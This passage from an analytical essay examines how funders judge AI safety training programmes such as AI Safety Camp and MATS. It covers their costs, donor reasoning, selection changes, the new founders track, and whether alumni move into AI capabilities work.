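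Donors' comments on AI Safety Camp's Manifund page show why some of them gave. Bushnaq cited the camp's record. Jay Bailey thought the camp was the cheapest way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, but admitted that this was "largely based on vibes". Austin Chen gave a small amount because the camp was popular and well endorsed. He had no first-hand view of the camp's quality and wondered whether other donors had stayed away because it had declined, as Habryka believed.

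The camp's low cost is a serious argument for funding it. Marius Hobbhahn, who had taken part in both programmes, estimated that it was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. He thought its projects were worse but still worth the money. The camp's organisers put its cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant. MATS later put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800, which is 14 to 68 times as much. A donor comparing the two still has to judge how much better a MATS project is, and Hobbhahn said he had not researched this.

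The camp became more selective. For the ninth edition, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the other proposals. Chris Leong, who had led a camp project, later urged them to filter projects more, arguing that newcomers need help learning which research matters. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required every project to have a sensible explanation of how it would reduce risk.

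After Linsefors stepped back, Robert Kralisch took over the research projects. AI Safety Camp's organisers reported in an appeal, apparently from before the 11th edition, that he had accepted 19 of 31 proposals. In its appeal for a 12th edition, AI Safety Camp promised to check applicants' research assumptions more rigorously.

This is roughly what critics had wanted, although the change of organiser could explain it equally well. But the organisers also doubled the number of projects on stopping or pausing AI, to 10, even though this field had not interested Habryka and had made Chen hesitate to give more. Two donors gave $15,000 specifically for these projects. Because donors disagreed about which research was worth doing, the camp could ignore one group's judgement and raise money from another.

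### Why funders pay for MATS

MATS raised money in much better circumstances. In a fundraising statement for its 2026 programmes, Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". It planned to expand its summer and winter programmes from 100 to 120 fellows each, add a third programme in the autumn, and offer senior researchers a residency of one to two years. The 40 additional summer and winter places would cost about $1.6 million a year. The larger summer programme went ahead, and the first autumn cohort began in September 2026.

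Kidd supported the request with the number of alumni working in AI safety, the organisations they had founded, the careers of former staff, two testimonials and participants' average rating of 9.4 out of 10. As evidence about the research, Kidd cited more than 120 papers and an h-index of 37 but described no findings. This is understandable in a short appeal, but a donor could not tell from it whether MATS's research had improved or whether 40 more fellows would do work as good as the first 200.

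The fullest public account of Coefficient Giving's thinking is *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team. Capacity-building is the funder's term for meta work that brings more talent into a field. Bergal reported that the team had given away over $150 million in 2025, and she named MATS among its biggest grantees. She was defending the whole category of grants, so her argument does not explain why MATS received any particular sum.

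Bergal began with the multiplier argument. If someone persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, the two will do almost twice as much as one would have alone. She acknowledged that this holds only if the direct work the recruiter gives up is not too valuable and recruiting is feasible. Her evidence was mainly about whether recruiting is feasible.

In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. In 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey by the same funder as evidence that field-building works.

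The survey is good evidence that these programmes can influence careers. But most of the people surveyed had entered the field, so the survey doesn't show how many others attended the same programmes and went elsewhere. Respondents who named a programme as an influence might also have chosen the same career without it. And a survey of career influences can't show whether the resulting research was any good.

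When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris for his opinion, he described MATS and his own organisation, Redwood Research, as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done, and thought it very unclear which had worked better. He said MATS had helped produce "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists". He thought it would have been a mistake to avoid working on MATS in its early days because it was meta work.

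His opinion is the best evidence in Bergal's essay that MATS has avoided the meta trap, because he runs a research organisation and was judging research. But it is a brief remark, and he mentors MATS fellows and has advised MATS on choosing mentors. Redwood has also hired from the programme. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood, took time off university to stay, and still works there.

Another of Bergal's examples shows how field-building can produce more field-builders. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and was invited to join the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022. This would be the usual career in a Club Club, but it is one among hundreds at MATS, and the programme he helped expand has produced research that others use.

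Some of Bergal's readers questioned whether research was the right thing to look at. One thought that most alignment work was useless, like most work in any field, and that people in AI safety do more good by helping others understand the risks or by building tools for coordination. If that is right, even a careful review of fellows' papers would miss most of MATS's effects, good or bad. Another expected that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. A third asked whether short timelines favour direct work over capacity-building. The reply was that newcomers often do useful work within a year, so most capacity-building still makes sense.

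### How much time funders have to read research

Grantmakers have little time to examine research closely. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving's AI staff estimated that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

At $30 million a year and 1,800 working hours, a grantmaker directs about $17,000 an hour. Spending a week on one fellowship's papers would take up time in which they would otherwise direct about $670,000. That could easily be worthwhile before a grant of several million dollars, since the papers might change the decision. It would be harder to justify for AI Safety Camp, whose entire minimal budget was $58,000. Coefficient Giving was advertising jobs, so it had a reason to emphasise how much money each new employee would control. But even at half the amount, grantmakers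 would be under strong pressure to use a quick proxy.

A funder could pay others to do this reading. The blind review of 40 MATS projects described earlier would cost about $90,000, slightly more than the cost of two additional fellows at Kidd's cost per fellow. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and has launched a Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time team may have more time for such work than Habryka had.

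### What MATS changed

The MATS selection analysis was meant to inform the design of the autumn 2026 programme. It recommends dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight, continuing to score publication records, rejecting the lowest-scoring 30 to 40% of applicants who reach the mentors' stage, and setting a clear policy on the use of AI in applications.

The winter 2027 MATS application still includes a coding assessment, which may have replaced CodeSignal's general test. MATS says autumn 2026 applicants took "track specific evaluations", which could include either test. MATS does not appear to have published its scoring rubric for these cohorts, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers still score publication records.

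One visible change fits the analysis less well. In summer 2026, applicants chose individual mentors after MATS scored their applications centrally. In autumn they chose before the central review, even though, according to the analysis, choosing early adds more friction than value for most applicants. MATS may have had good reasons, such as wanting mentors' fields to influence the review, but there is no public evidence that the analysis changed the process.

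Even if MATS had adopted every recommendation, it would have been responding mainly to mentors' scores and rankings. Almost none of the analysis depends on judgements of finished research. The analysis also includes a warning not to expect much from better selection, on the grounds that applicant quality matters more than the rubric.

If MATS had dropped a mentor because earlier fellows' research turned out badly, that would be clearer evidence of object-level feedback, but no public case is known. The two mentors whose removal Kidd defended are not a clear example, since he maintained that both did important research. Three mentors' streams dropped out before or during selection for summer 2026, and the selection analysis gives no reasons. MATS may act on such judgements privately, since publishing them would embarrass volunteers. Its advisers' ratings of prospective mentors have certainly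 affected which research it supports, but advisers rate what a mentor is likely to do, which need not involve reading past fellows' work.

### Training founders

MATS's largest change in 2026 was to train people who don't do research. Fellows in its founding and field-building track spend ten weeks creating an organisation or programme. The argument for the track is that management is now the field's bottleneck. MATS lists Bergal and a Coefficient Giving request for proposals among its sources of project ideas.

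The funder describes a similar shortage. A footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* names a lack of available founders as another constraint. Bergal went further, arguing that many people now being hired by technical and policy organisations would do more good by starting or helping to lead a capacity-building organisation. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, would also move a "decent number" of researchers into such work.

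People who see many grant applications therefore support MATS's diagnosis, but they also fund MATS, which gives it an interest in agreeing with them. MATS seems to have opened the track because of a shared view of what the field lacks. Nobody has pointed to a review of fellows' research that led to the decision.

The obvious objection is that many steps separate MATS from any work that people can judge. Suppose a fellow finishes in December 2026 with a plan for a research organisation. If it takes six months to raise money, six to hire researchers and nine to produce a first paper, the paper will appear in September 2028. By then, MATS will have run five more cohorts and be about to start a sixth. Some founders will move faster, but others will start organisations that never do research.

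The distance varies greatly between projects. One stream contributes to a prototype data centre designed to reach SL5, a security standard meant to stop even the most capable governments from stealing AI models. Engineers can test parts of the design by trying to break in, so the project may be easier to judge than many papers. Another mentor wants fellows to write detailed research agendas on how society could withstand AI-related shocks, and specialists can criticise the agendas within weeks.

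Other projects are much further from object-level work. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems, wants fellows to run events to attract people to its field. Halcyon, which backs start-ups, offers a project in which fellows search thousands of contacts for people its companies might hire. A fellow could do this search well even if the companies did little for safety.

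MATS could set targets for such projects before they begin, as Charity Science did for its fundraising. For the recruiting project, it could ask each company after a year which hires it would not otherwise have found and what those people had done. For an event, it could follow a sample of attendees and compare them with people who applied but could not come. These checks would measure the next step in the chain, but someone else would still have to judge the value of the eventual research.

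New funding would be a poor main test of a fellowship's success. Coefficient Giving funds MATS and is a likely funder of organisations that MATS fellows start. If it counted those organisations as evidence that MATS works, and MATS cited the funding they received as evidence of success, both could conclude that the programme was succeeding before anyone had examined the organisations' work.

MATS has a reasonable answer to the objection. A MATS alumnus co-founded Apollo Research, and outsiders can now read much of its research. If the field lacks managers, a programme that trained only researchers because papers are easier to count would make the error described in the previous section. The longer chain makes the new track harder to evaluate, but it may still be a good investment. In his comments for Bergal, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that the field does too little capacity-building,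 but he wanted more of it to come from people who also do object-level work, because he considers the two complementary.

### Do fellows go on to advance AI capabilities?

Training could also do harm if fellows use what they learn to make AI more powerful. A reader of Bergal's essay called this their main concern. Another replied with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio can improve while dangerous systems arrive sooner, so the net effect depends on how much each additional person contributes.

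MATS's early data are reassuring but limited. Of the 72 alumni who answered its 2024 survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Even if those who replied were typical, the true share working on capabilities could be as high as about 7%, and alumni in capabilities jobs may have been less willing to answer.

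Later figures conflict. In November 2025, Kidd estimated that 80% of alumni worked on safety and about 2% on capabilities at leading AI companies, a ratio of 40 to 1. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, someone writing for MATS, probably Kidd, reported a ratio of 8 to 1, based on data that follow alumni over time. If 80% of alumni work on safety, that ratio would mean about 10% work on capabilities. The 2% figure may leave out capabilities jobs at smaller companies, but MATS would have to publish its definitions to confirm this.

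The same commenter now thought that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 was also defensible. MATS had used 5 to 10 in 2023. At any of these values, a programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities does far more good than harm. It would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about the value of safety research, which placement data don't measure.

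Job titles can also obscure harmful work. One of Bergal's readers worried about methods that make today's models reliable enough to deploy but would fail on much more intelligent systems. Someone developing such a method would count as a safety researcher while helping companies deploy models faster. Reviewers can use fellows' papers to examine whether a method mainly reduces a risk or mainly improves a product.

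Another reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely, out of earlier efforts to draw people into work on existential risk, and that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good if these companies count. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the benefits of having a community that had worried about AI for years. He found it plausible that the total was still negative, and expected some kinds of capacity-building to be very good and others very bad. His rough test was whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. Bergal doubted that the movement had sped AI up by much, and thought it would have even less effect in future because so much money now goes into AI from elsewhere.

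AI Safety Camp's organisers are more critical of AI companies, but their statistics do not reflect this. They reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety, and their list of these jobs included some at OpenAI and DeepMind. Below the list, they wrote that they considered positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and had serious concerns about the other leading companies. When Chen said he was hesitant to fund the stop and pause projects, Ellen defended the projects but also criticised the camp's record. Ellen was unsure how far the camp had taught people to avoid making things worse, and wrote that alumni going to work at OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us".
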